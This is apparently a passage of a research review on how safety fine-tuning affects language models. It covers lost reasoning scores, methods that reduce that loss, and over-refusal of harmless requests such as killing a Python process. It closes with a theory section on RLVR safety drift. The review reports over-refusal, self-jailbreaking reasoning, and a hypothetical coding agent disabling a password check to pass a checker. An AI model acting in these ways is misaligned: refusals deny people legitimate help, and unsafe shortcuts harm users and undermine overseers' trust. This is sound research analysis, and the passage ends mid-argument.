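Xie and colleagues tuned s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on R1-ACT, a safety dataset in which every chain of thought follows the same three steps. The model's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 28.7 to 4.3. Most questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10, and a model that scores 4.3 must often be failing to give a usable answer. It may have refused, run past the 5,000-token limit or written its answer in a form the grader did not recognise.

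Xie and colleagues also found that models tuned on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 tended to repeat stock phrases from their safety examples. They say this is why the DirectRefusal models' answers to maths problems shared so few words with the original model's. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that models tuned on DirectRefusal often refuse coding problems unless something forces them to write code. Some of the safety tax measured on reasoning tests may therefore be over-refusal.

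### Rewriting the safety examples

Xie and colleagues, who include the lead author of *Safety Tax*, suspected that the cost comes from training a model on text unlike its own. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), has the model rewrite its safety examples before training on them:

1. The researchers show the model a chain of thought from the safety dataset and ask it to express the reasoning in its own words. They do the same with the final answer.
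2. They discard any rewritten text that runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, and use the original text instead.
3. They tune the model on the result with SFT, using the same learning rate and number of passes as Huang and colleagues.

The experiments used s1.1-7B and three datasets. Before safety tuning, the model averaged 57.8 on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe answers to an average of 38.3% of harmful prompts across three tests.

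| Dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples with DGR recovered much of the reasoning score lost in safety tuning. In a test on s1.1-32B, the average score fell from 68.4 to 47.0 after tuning on the original examples, but only to 60.1 after tuning on the rewritten ones. Even with DGR, scores still fell by 8 to 16 points in all four cases.

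It is less clear that matching the model's own style caused the gains. When a model rewrites the same six words 1,000 times, the examples also become more varied and probably longer. Rewriting added 30.2 points for DirectRefusal and 21.2 for R1-ACT, which both had fixed patterns, but only 3.4 for STAR-1, which already had varied chains of thought. This is what one would expect if breaking up the fixed patterns caused most of the gain.

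To support their explanation, Xie and colleagues measured how similar each tuned model's answers on MATH500 were to the original model's. As the number of original DirectRefusal examples rose from 100 to 600, the answers became less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all, similarity increased and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. But a model that refuses to answer a maths problem will score badly on both similarity and accuracy, whatever the cause, so the correlation doesn't show that unfamiliar training text caused the drop in accuracy.

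Both experiments seem to include a model tuned on 600 original examples, yet its accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. If training runs can differ this much by chance, the 3.4-point gain for STAR-1 is weak evidence of a real improvement.

The evaluation's absolute scores are also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2 on MATH500, and s1.1-7B, the reasoning model built from it, scored 81.4. On MMLU-Pro, the score fell from 57.4 to 28.7. Reasoning training is unlikely to have destroyed half of the model's knowledge, so the token limit and the required answer format probably affected the scores. Xie and colleagues measured over-refusal for models tuned on the original datasets but not for those tuned on the rewritten ones, so DGR's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

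### Restricting the update

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the DirectRefusal examples as they were and limited how training could change the model. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to make fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is the rank of the correction and $\alpha$ sets the correction's size. For a $5{,}000 \times 5{,}000$ matrix, full fine-tuning can change 25 million numbers independently. With a rank of 1, LoRA trains only 10,000.

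The idea came from earlier research suggesting that refusal depends on only one or a few directions inside a model, which would mean that a small correction should be enough to teach it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning instead changes most layers in many directions, with an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100. They argue that the unnecessary changes disturb the model's reasoning.

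They tested three DeepSeek distilled models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal made the models safer but worse at reasoning, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did, but kept their reasoning scores close to those of the original models on AIME, GPQA and two coding benchmarks. The 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on coding and the 8-billion-parameter one on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. These tests allowed up to 32,768 tokens and averaged eight answers per question, so cut-off answers and chance are less likely to have distorted the results than in the DGR tests.

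A higher rank didn't help. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was enough to change one of the three matrices in each layer's feed-forward block (the part that transforms each token's representation separately). Changing only the middle 16 of the 48 layers worked about as well on AIME and GPQA as changing all of them, and only slightly worse on coding. Changing only the early or late layers gave worse results.

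Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analyse a simple linear model that has learned one task, standing for reasoning, and then trains on another, standing for safety. If LoRA's rank is high enough to learn the new task, the loss on the old one satisfies

$$L_{\text{old}} \le C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\text{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{old}})} + o(1)$$

Here $C$ is the loss of a model that always predicts zero, $\Delta$ is the chosen rank minus the rank the new task needs, and $o(1)$ is a term that becomes negligible when the data contain little noise. The intrinsic dimension, $\text{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{old}})$, is roughly the number of independent directions the old task uses. Suppose safety needs a rank of 1 and a developer chooses 4, so $\Delta = 3$. If the old task uses 100 directions, the loss is at most about 3% of $C$. If it uses 5, the loss could be as high as 60% of $C$.

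In the same linear model, full fine-tuning makes the model forget the old task completely, with a loss of at least $C$. This result assumes that the two tasks use entirely separate directions and that training continues until it converges. In practice, safety tuning usually stops much sooner, and models do not forget everything.

The analysis predicts that LoRA should protect complex abilities better than simple ones. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman safety-tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and measured how well it still followed instructions. LoRA no longer gave a good compromise between safety and usefulness. This fits the prediction if following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning does, but they did not measure that. The model was also much smaller than the others.

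The study does not cover jailbreaks or over-refusal. Omitting over-refusal matters more here, because DirectRefusal contains only harmful requests and so does nothing to discourage over-refusal.

Xie and colleagues also tried a version of LoRA, and their result conflicts with this one. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples left their model exactly as unsafe as before on all three main safety tests. They used a lower learning rate and stored the model's weights at lower precision, which may be why. With rewritten examples, the same set-up raised the average share of safe answers from 38.3% to 98.7% and the reasoning score from 57.8 to 59.2.

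### Changing what the examples teach

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of safety examples on four reasoning models in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, which appeared at ACL, a leading language processing conference, in July 2026. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected safe responses written in different ways. Each training set had 1,000 of these responses, plus 100 harmless prompts from XSTest with ordinary answers.

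The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are below. The reasoning score is an average over MATH500, AIME and a coding benchmark. The harmful-answer rate is an average over 50 harmful questions asked plainly and with two kinds of jailbreak.

| Safety examples | Reasoning | Harmful-answer rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.5 | 52.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, no special prompt | 73.0 | 31.3% | 0.7% |
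| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, prompted to watch for risks | 75.6 | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with a stricter prompt | 73.4 | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| Short reasoning from GPT-4o | 75.3 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Checklist of harm categories | 74.8 | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| Fixed refusal without reasoning | 54.4 | 26.7% | 3.3% |

Only the fixed refusal caused a large loss in reasoning ability, and it was also one of the least effective at preventing harmful answers. Length didn't cause the loss, because the examples from GPT-4o caused no measurable loss even though they averaged about 155 tokens, compared with about 400 for those written under the stricter prompt.

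Tuning on fixed refusals affected each model differently. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 92.2 to 52.2 on MATH500 but did slightly better on coding. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9 to 25.9 on coding but kept its AIME score and lost less than two points on MATH500. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost nothing on average but didn't become any safer. General damage to reasoning should have affected both maths and coding. It seems more likely that the models learned to skip their reasoning, or to refuse, on certain kinds of prompt, though Zhang and colleagues do not report checking this.

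The paper concludes that good safety examples leave reasoning largely intact, but this holds less well for some of the four models than for others. With the stricter prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average fell from 47.2 to 41.9, and it solved 37 fewer problems on MATH500. Qwen3-14B's average fell from 80.0 to 76.6.

The study also helps explain why datasets like SafeChain may improve safety so little. In its unprompted reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 often rejected a harmful request but then considered playing along with its framing, for instance by keeping a fictional character the user had asked for. A safety filter removed other kinds of examples but not these, so their share doubled from 33% to 66%. In a test with 250 examples, excluding only the other risky kinds made no difference, while excluding these as well reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

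Zhang and colleagues also tested the RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 models, which other groups had released. Both groups started with the same DeepSeek distilled models, which had already been trained to reason, and tuned them on safety examples. RealSafe-R1 used 15,000 examples, written by DeepSeek-R1 when prompted to watch for risks, and STAR-1 used 1,000.

| Model | Reasoning | Harmful-answer rate | Over-refusal rate |
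|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 58.4 | 63.3% | 0.8% |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 58.9 | 18.7% | 34.0% |
| 7B, RealSafe-R1 | 58.3 | 3.3% | 36.0% |
| 32B, original | 73.5 | 52.0% | 2.0% |
| 32B, STAR-1 | 70.6 | 19.3% | 12.4% |
| 32B, RealSafe-R1 | 72.3 | 5.3% | 16.0% |

The losses in reasoning are small, at most 2.9 points, and could be due to chance. The main drawback is over-refusal, with the smaller models refusing about a third of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues' own models refused fewer, but they were trained on 100 prompts from XSTest and tested on another 150 from the same set. Each safety test used only 50 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 2 points.

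### Mixing safety into reasoning training

Yong and Bach mixed safety examples into the reasoning training instead of adding a separate safety stage. The original s1.1-7B came from tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 science and maths problems with worked reasoning. Yong and Bach repeated this training from the same instruct model, but added random samples of different sizes from STAR-1. The mix with 50 safety examples, about 5% of the total, produced the model they call SAFE-S1.1-7B.

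SAFE-S1.1-7B gave harmful answers to 4.9% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B. It showed no loss of accuracy on GPQA and MATH500. The safety result also held for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose harmful-answer rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. Jailbreaks worked more often, drawing harmful answers from SAFE-S1.1-7B on 19.7% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 90.7% for s1.1-7B.

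In Yong and Bach's experiments, safety training did not remove self-jailbreaking, in which a model reasons its way into complying with a harmful request in its chain of thought. About 37% of the trained model's safe responses still contained an attempt to self-jailbreak. Yong and Bach did not report over-refusal.

Their experiment doesn't show why mixing worked so well. It may have worked because SAFE-S1.1-7B was trained on safety and reasoning examples together, or because only 50 of the examples were about safety. To find out, researchers would have to add the same 50 examples after reasoning training and measure how much reasoning ability the model lost. Xie and colleagues ran a similar test when they tuned the finished s1.1-7B on 10 examples from STAR-1, which raised its average share of safe answers from 38.3% to 98.2%, but they didn't report its reasoning scores.

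### Which features predict a large cost

The best predictor of lost reasoning ability is training on fixed refusals with little or no reasoning. Two independent groups compared such examples with other kinds on the same models. In Huang and colleagues' study, s1.1-32B lost 31 points with DirectRefusal and 7 with SafeChain. In Zhang and colleagues' study, fixed refusals caused the only losses of more than 10 points. However, the LoRA results show that training on fixed refusals doesn't always reduce reasoning ability.

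The evidence is mixed on whether safety tuning harms reasoning more when the training text is unlike the model's own. DGR and the DeepSeek model's small loss with SafeChain suggest that it does. But unfamiliar text alone does not necessarily cause a loss. Zhang and colleagues also tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, on safety examples written by other companies' models. Its reasoning score was 58.4 before this tuning. It scored 58.3 after training on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59.7 with GPT-4o and 59.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

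In every experiment with a large loss, safety training was a separate stage after reasoning training. The same was true of several experiments with almost no loss, including those on the released STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 models. Separate safety training may be risky mainly when combined with other features. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, s1.1-7B lost 17 points after training on STAR-1's data, while the released STAR-1 models lost at most 3. The models, training settings and tests all differed, so it isn't possible to say which of these differences mattered.

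Leaving ordinary tasks out of the training mix clearly increases over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues left out their 100 harmless prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model's over-refusal rate rose to as much as 54.7%. Its reasoning score stayed close to the original with or without those prompts. The evidence that ordinary tasks also protect reasoning comes mostly from SAFE-S1.1-7B, whose training mix was 95% ordinary tasks.

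The size of the weight changes also seems to matter. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues got the best results with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and higher rates made both reasoning and safety worse. Huang and colleagues used a rate ten times as high, as did Xie and colleagues for full fine-tuning. LoRA, which also limits these changes, preserved reasoning even at that higher rate and with DirectRefusal's fixed refusals.

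All these experiments used SFT for safety tuning, so they didn't measure how much reasoning ability is lost with reinforcement-learning methods such as NSPO, which is designed to protect other skills during safety training. For SFT, the 31-point loss that made the safety tax well known is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. It came from training every weight at a high learning rate on identical short refusals, with no ordinary tasks mixed in.

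## Experiments on refusals of harmless requests

Programmers "kill" a process when they stop a running program. If a user asks "How do I kill a Python process?", a helpful model explains how to find the process's ID and pass it to the `kill` command, as in an example from *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025). In 2023, users reported that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to help with this. A model that refuses may still be able to explain the command, so the refusal can make it less helpful without making it less capable. A coding benchmark won't detect such refusals unless its questions contain similar wording.

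In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found that adding safety examples to instruction tuning made models safer, but adding too many made them refuse safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *XSTest* (2023), which introduced the test set of that name, attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to words like "kill".

### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models learn to refuse in response to harmless wording as well as alarming words, because most of the wording in a harmful prompt is harmless. In one of their examples, a user wants help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but a model that learns to refuse this prompt also learns to link refusal with "Can you help me", with making a video and with endorsing a product.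 They call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

Suppose the safety data include a request to kill the antivirus process on an employer's server without anyone noticing. The harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" is also about stopping a process, so a model trained to refuse the first request may refuse this one too.

Xue and colleagues identify triggers as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in each harmful training prompt, then rewrites the prompt, changing only what it must to remove the harm.
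2. The researchers give the rewritten prompt back to GPT-4o. If it doesn't answer helpfully, they repeat the extraction with a different random seed.
3. GPT-4o also writes three versions of each trigger that are progressively less like the original. A request about legally retrieving documents from an office filing cabinet ends up as a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

They then tuned models on a weighted mix of harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers:

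$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$$

One model, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, refused 3.6% of the triggers before tuning and 100% after tuning on harmful prompts alone ($\alpha = 1$). With $\alpha = 0.2$, it refused 71.4% of the triggers but only 45.4% of the least similar versions. In a tuned Llama 2 model, the harmless prompts that were refused also had internal representations closer to those of the triggers than the prompts that were answered did. This correlation doesn't show that the similarity caused the refusals, because a suspicious-sounding prompt could resemble the triggers but be refused for some other reason.

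The remedy is to use the triggers themselves, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless training data. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, the general instruction set, using three training methods. These were ordinary SFT, prefilled SFT, and reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward that checks whether an answer is harmful. In prefilled SFT, each example answer starts as if to comply and then refuses, so that the model learns to recover from a bad start.

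The table shows averages over three sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless ones. The averages are recalculated from the individual results because the paper's summary scores are inconsistent (the same untuned Llama 3 model scores 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another).

| Model and method | Harmless training data | Harmful-answer rate | Over-refusal rate | Maths problems refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
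| Llama 3, before tuning | | 83.4% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3, SFT | Alpaca | 0.5% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3, SFT | Triggers | 4.4% | 28.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 2.8% | 34.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Triggers | 13.3% | 16.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, before tuning | | 85.5% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, SFT | Alpaca | 0.3% | 67.5% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5, SFT | Triggers | 3.2% | 28.5% | 0% |
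| Llama 2, before tuning | | 48.7% | 13.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2, prefilled SFT | Alpaca | 7.2% | 57.3% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2, prefilled SFT | Triggers | 12.0% | 22.2% | 1.0% |

With all three methods, models trained on triggers refused far fewer harmless requests than models trained with Alpaca, but they answered more harmful ones. The SFT results don't support Xue and colleagues' claim that their method brings refusals below the level before tuning. On general chat prompts, for example, Llama 3 refused 5% before tuning and 21.1% afterward.

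The last column shows how often the models refused grade-school maths problems, not how many they solved, so it isn't evidence for or against a safety tax. The refusals are also a problem for the theory, because Llama 3 refused nearly all of these problems after SFT with Alpaca, even though they share little wording with harmful requests. Refusal seems to have spread well beyond prompts that resemble the triggers.

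The researchers got better evidence by replacing the triggers with their less similar versions. Refusals of general chat prompts rose from 21.1% to 54.6% with the second version and 60.3% with the third, about the same as with Alpaca. The harmful-answer rate on one test fell from 8.0% to about 4%. Harmless examples therefore seem to work best when they closely match the harmful ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a safe answer without such a phrase counts as harmful.

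Another explanation, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is that models learn during pretraining to represent toxic and merely toxic-sounding prompts similarly, so refusals learned on one kind carry over to the other. This is compatible with refusal triggers, but pretraining can't be the whole cause, because over-refusal also depends on how the training answers are worded.

### The wording and number of safety examples

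Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by training four pretrained models on the same harmful prompts with different answers. Some answers were bare refusals such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", some explained why the request was harmful without refusing, and some did both. Each training set had 256 harmful prompts and 1,024 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The capability score is an average over six benchmarks, including MMLU and grade-school maths.

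| Model | Training answers | Harmful requests answered (two tests) | XSTest refusals | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bare refusal | 3%, 2% | 52% | 53.9 |
| | Explanation only | 2%, 6% | 29% | 53.3 |
| | Refusal and explanation | 2%, 2% | 61% | 54.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Bare refusal | 5%, 1% | 44% | 46.2 |
| | Explanation only | 4%, 6% | 25% | 47.7 |
| | Refusal and explanation | 1%, 0% | 51% | 47.1 |

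Capability varied by at most 1.5 points across these models, while refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled in some cases. The refusal rates are high partly because Kim and Kim's judge counted any answer that included a disclaimer as a refusal.

They also varied the number of harmful examples. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Harmful examples | XSTest refusals, bare refusal | Harmful requests answered | XSTest refusals, explanation only | Harmful requests answered |
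|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 2–3% | 29% | 2–6% |
| 512 | 68% | 0% | 25% | 2–4% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 0–1% | 29% | 1–3% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 0–1% | 30% | 0–2% |

Increasing the number of bare refusals from 256 to 2,048 raised over-refusal by 32 points and made the model at most 2 points safer on either test. Nearly all of the safety gain had come by 512 examples. The other models also refused more harmless prompts as the number of bare refusals grew, though the rate rose by only 15 points for Mistral and 10 for Gemma. Explanations didn't fully prevent the increase. With them, Qwen2.5-7B still went from refusing 35% of the harmless prompts to 46%.

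The repeated opening seems to be part of the problem. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", Llama's refusals on XSTest rose from 29% to 56%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Varying the wording of the refusals lowered the rate from 61% to 45%. Fixed answers also caused the largest losses in the experiments on reasoning.

To test the effect of single words, the researchers added refusals only to the roughly 51 training answers whose prompts contained a particular word, then asked 50 harmless questions containing that word. The number of questions answered fell from 41 to 38 for "kill" and from 44 to 36 for "shoot". A model can learn to refuse because of one word, but the drop for "kill" was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that a refusal of the Python question usually has more than one cause.

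### What each gain in safety costs

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, varied the mix of training data instead. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the prompts that drew both harmful and safe answers. They tuned the model on its own safe answers to either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. In the mixed versions, they alternated these examples with an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, paired with the model's own helpful answers.

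| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless lookalikes | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half, jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |

Across these four points, refusals of harmless lookalikes rise faster as the model gets safer. As the rate of successful jailbreaks falls from 11.5% to 7.9%, these refusals rise by about 2 percentage points for each point the jailbreak rate drops. The ratio is about 7 for the next step, to 5.1%, and about 12 for the last, to 2.1%. A model with 3 billion parameters followed a similar pattern, with ratios of about 3, 4 and 10. The steps don't isolate the effect of the mix, because the choice of jailbreak prompts also changes.

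A control model trained on ordinary harmless prompts refused 32.4% of the lookalikes, so fine-tuning alone explains only a small part of the rise to 83.8%. Training on the model's own answers, which may help protect reasoning, didn't prevent over-refusal.

Two studies of reasoning models measured over-refusal, safety and reasoning. *STAR-1* (2025) tested the effect of turning harmful requests from its safety dataset, also called STAR-1, into harmless examples and adding them to the training data. Averaged over two models, over-refusal fell from 31.1% to 21.9%, unsafe answers rose from 6.0% to 9.7%, and the reasoning score rose from 56.3 to 57.2. Zhang and colleagues added 100 harmless prompts to the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model. Over-refusal fell from as much as 54.7% to between 6.7% and 12.0%, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%. Reasoning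 stayed stable as they raised the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000.

Adding more safety data can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) describes adding different amounts of safety data while training models on maths problems. Larger shares of examples from the BeaverTails dataset made the models less safe. A few examples from another dataset, Aegis, made them much safer, but adding more sometimes made attacks succeed more often.

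### Are some of these refusals justified?

Using an over-refusal test means assuming that the model should answer every prompt in it. This is debatable for some prompts. For example, OR-Bench includes a question about how to safely and legally bring prohibited items into a secure area for a demonstration, which a cautious person might also decline to answer.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, reply that whether a good answer is possible matters more than how the prompt sounds. They use a common definition of over-refusal, which is failing to give a helpful response when "a safe and plausible answer is possible". For example, a model can help a shopkeeper prevent theft by describing common shoplifting methods to watch for. They also acknowledge that "refusal is a false binary", because a model can often help with part of a request and leave out the dangerous part.

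They also estimate how many truly harmful prompts got past their screening. The three models that voted on each prompt accepted 96% of safe prompts and 16% of harmful ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are harmful, the share of harmful prompts among those accepted is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.16}{900 \times 0.96 + 100 \times 0.16} \approx 1.8\%$$

The 1.8% error rate is reassuring for the full set of 80,000 prompts but not for the hard subset, about 1,000 prompts that several strong models refused. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so harmful prompts that the screening missed are more likely to be in the hard subset. At a rate of 1.8%, the full set would contain about 1,440 harmful prompts. If only a fifth of them were in the hard subset, they would make up more than a quarter of it.

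Some researchers now put debatable prompts in a separate category from harmless and harmful ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks, of which 5,914 are classed as harmless, 1,149 as controversial and 601 as harmful. Responses can be ambiguous too. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three of the researchers labelled a model's responses to XSTest and disagreed on about 11% of them, mostly where the model had partly complied.

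The objection is a good reason not to treat 0% over-refusal as the goal, especially on the hard subset of OR-Bench. But it doesn't explain refusals of unambiguous requests, such as how to kill a Python process, or the large increases in over-refusal after safety tuning. Gupta and colleagues' model refused seven times as many plain harmless prompts after training only on jailbreaks, and Xue and colleagues' model refused maths problems.

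### Does reinforcement learning reduce over-refusal?

In these studies, reinforcement learning reduces over-refusal only when the reward also favours helpful answers, usually to harmless prompts. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) first trained a small Qwen2.5 model on harmful prompts alone, with a reward for safe answers. The reward soon stopped rising, the answers became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests.

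The reward makes this outcome likely. "I'm sorry" is a safe answer to any harmful prompt, so it always earns the full reward. If the training data contain no question like the one about the Python process, the model never loses reward for refusing such a question. When all the sampled answers to a prompt are equally safe, GRPO does not push the model towards a more useful reply.

Kim and colleagues then added harmless prompts, including borderline ones from OR-Bench, and used a separate model to reward helpful answers to them. They varied the share of harmful prompts in a 2,000-prompt training set from 10% to 90%. Larger shares made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Adding the borderline prompts reduced refusals with little effect on safety. Rewarding helpfulness on the harmful prompts gave a similar tradeoff, though over a narrower range. *From Hard Refusals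 to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, which also gives unhelpful answers a low reward even if they are safe.

With the same prompts and similar amounts of compute, reinforcement learning still gave a better balance of safety and compliance than SFT, whose results hardly changed with the share of harmful prompts. But the rewards came from a moderation model and a preference model, so this wasn't RLVR in the sense of checking answers against a known solution.

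Xue and colleagues got a less favourable result with rule-based rewards. Their reinforcement learning runs included harmless data, but over-refusal rose from 6.5% to 34.9% with Alpaca and to 16.2% with triggers. Both increases were smaller than with SFT, but the models also gave more harmful answers. With Alpaca, the advantage over SFT came mostly from ordinary tasks. Llama 3 refused 99.1% of database questions after SFT and 2.1% after reinforcement learning. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the refusal rate was 99.9% after SFT and 98.5% after reinforcement learning.

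In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) conclude that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason about safety only partly reduces over-refusal. They argue that the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made, which fits Ri and colleagues' finding that models usually decide early in their thinking. Their method rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. It too rewards helpful answers to harmless prompts, to keep the model from refusing everything.

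## What theory says about verifiable rewards and safety

A program that checks maths answers doesn't reward a model for refusing harmful requests more or less often. Cho and colleagues formalise this intuition and prove that RLVR can raise a model's success rate without changing its safety. The proof holds for the idealised model they define, but it has little bearing on harmful prompts outside the training set, which are the ones safety tests use.

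### How the proof works

The idealised model answers a prompt in two steps. It first picks a token path $r$ (roughly, a way of approaching the answer) from a finite list, with probability $p_{\text{ref}}(r)$ before training. It then writes the answer along that path. Each path has fixed probabilities of success, $g(r)$, and of being safe, $s(r)$. Training can change only how often the model picks each path.

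The argument then runs as follows:

1. For any new set of path probabilities $q$, the RLVR objective on this prompt is

$$F(q) = \sum_r q(r)\,g(r) - \beta \sum_r q(r)\log\frac{q(r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r)}$$

2. Define a particular set of probabilities, $p^*$, by multiplying each starting probability by a weight $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$, so that they add up to 1:

$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z}$$

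3. Rearranging the objective gives $F(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^*)$. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best possible policy.

4. The safety rate under $p^*$ is $\mathbb{E}[s\,w]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, where both averages use the starting probabilities. Subtracting the starting safety rate, $\mathbb{E}[s]$, gives the safety drift:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,w] - \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

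Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the drift, but they prove in their appendix that the two sides are equal, so the formula also gives its direction. Safety improves if successful paths tend to be safer and worsens if they tend to be less safe. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and there is no drift.

For example, suppose a developer trains a coding agent to repair a web service, and the checker tests only whether the service runs again. An unsafe repair might switch off the password check. The model has four paths, each of which always succeeds or always fails and is always safe or always unsafe. With $\beta = 1$, the successful paths have a weight of $e \approx 2.72$ and the failing ones a weight of 1. The table gives three possible sets of starting probabilities:

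| Path | Weight | Safe repairs work more often | Success and safety independent | Unsafe repairs work more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, safe | 2.72 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Succeeds, unsafe | 2.72 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Fails, safe | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Fails, unsafe | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Safety before training | | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Safety after training | | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

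When safe repairs work more often, the weighted probabilities are 1.087, 0.272, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.859. The two safe paths make up (1.087 + 0.3) / 1.859 ≈ 0.75 of this total. The success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.73 in all three cases, but when most successful repairs are unsafe, safety falls by 14 points.

The checker in this example is always right about whether the service runs, so independence can fail even when the model doesn't cheat on the reward. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes violations of this kind, in which the reward measures useful work accurately but doesn't cover limits on how the model may do it.

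### Small KL penalties and the worst-case bound

Developers use a $\beta$ much smaller than 1. Cho and colleagues list 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses 0.001 when training on grade-school maths. *LORE* (2025), which trains a model to judge search results, drops the KL penalty, a case the theorem does not cover.

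With $\beta = 0.001$, a successful path has a weight of $e^{1000}$, so the best policy practically never picks a failing one. Safety after training is then the share of successful paths that are safe, which is 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40 in the three cases above. If $p$ is the starting success rate, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the safety rates of successful and failing paths, the drift in this limit is

$$\text{drift} = (1-p)(s_1 - s_0)$$

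Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for prompts where success and safety are not independent:

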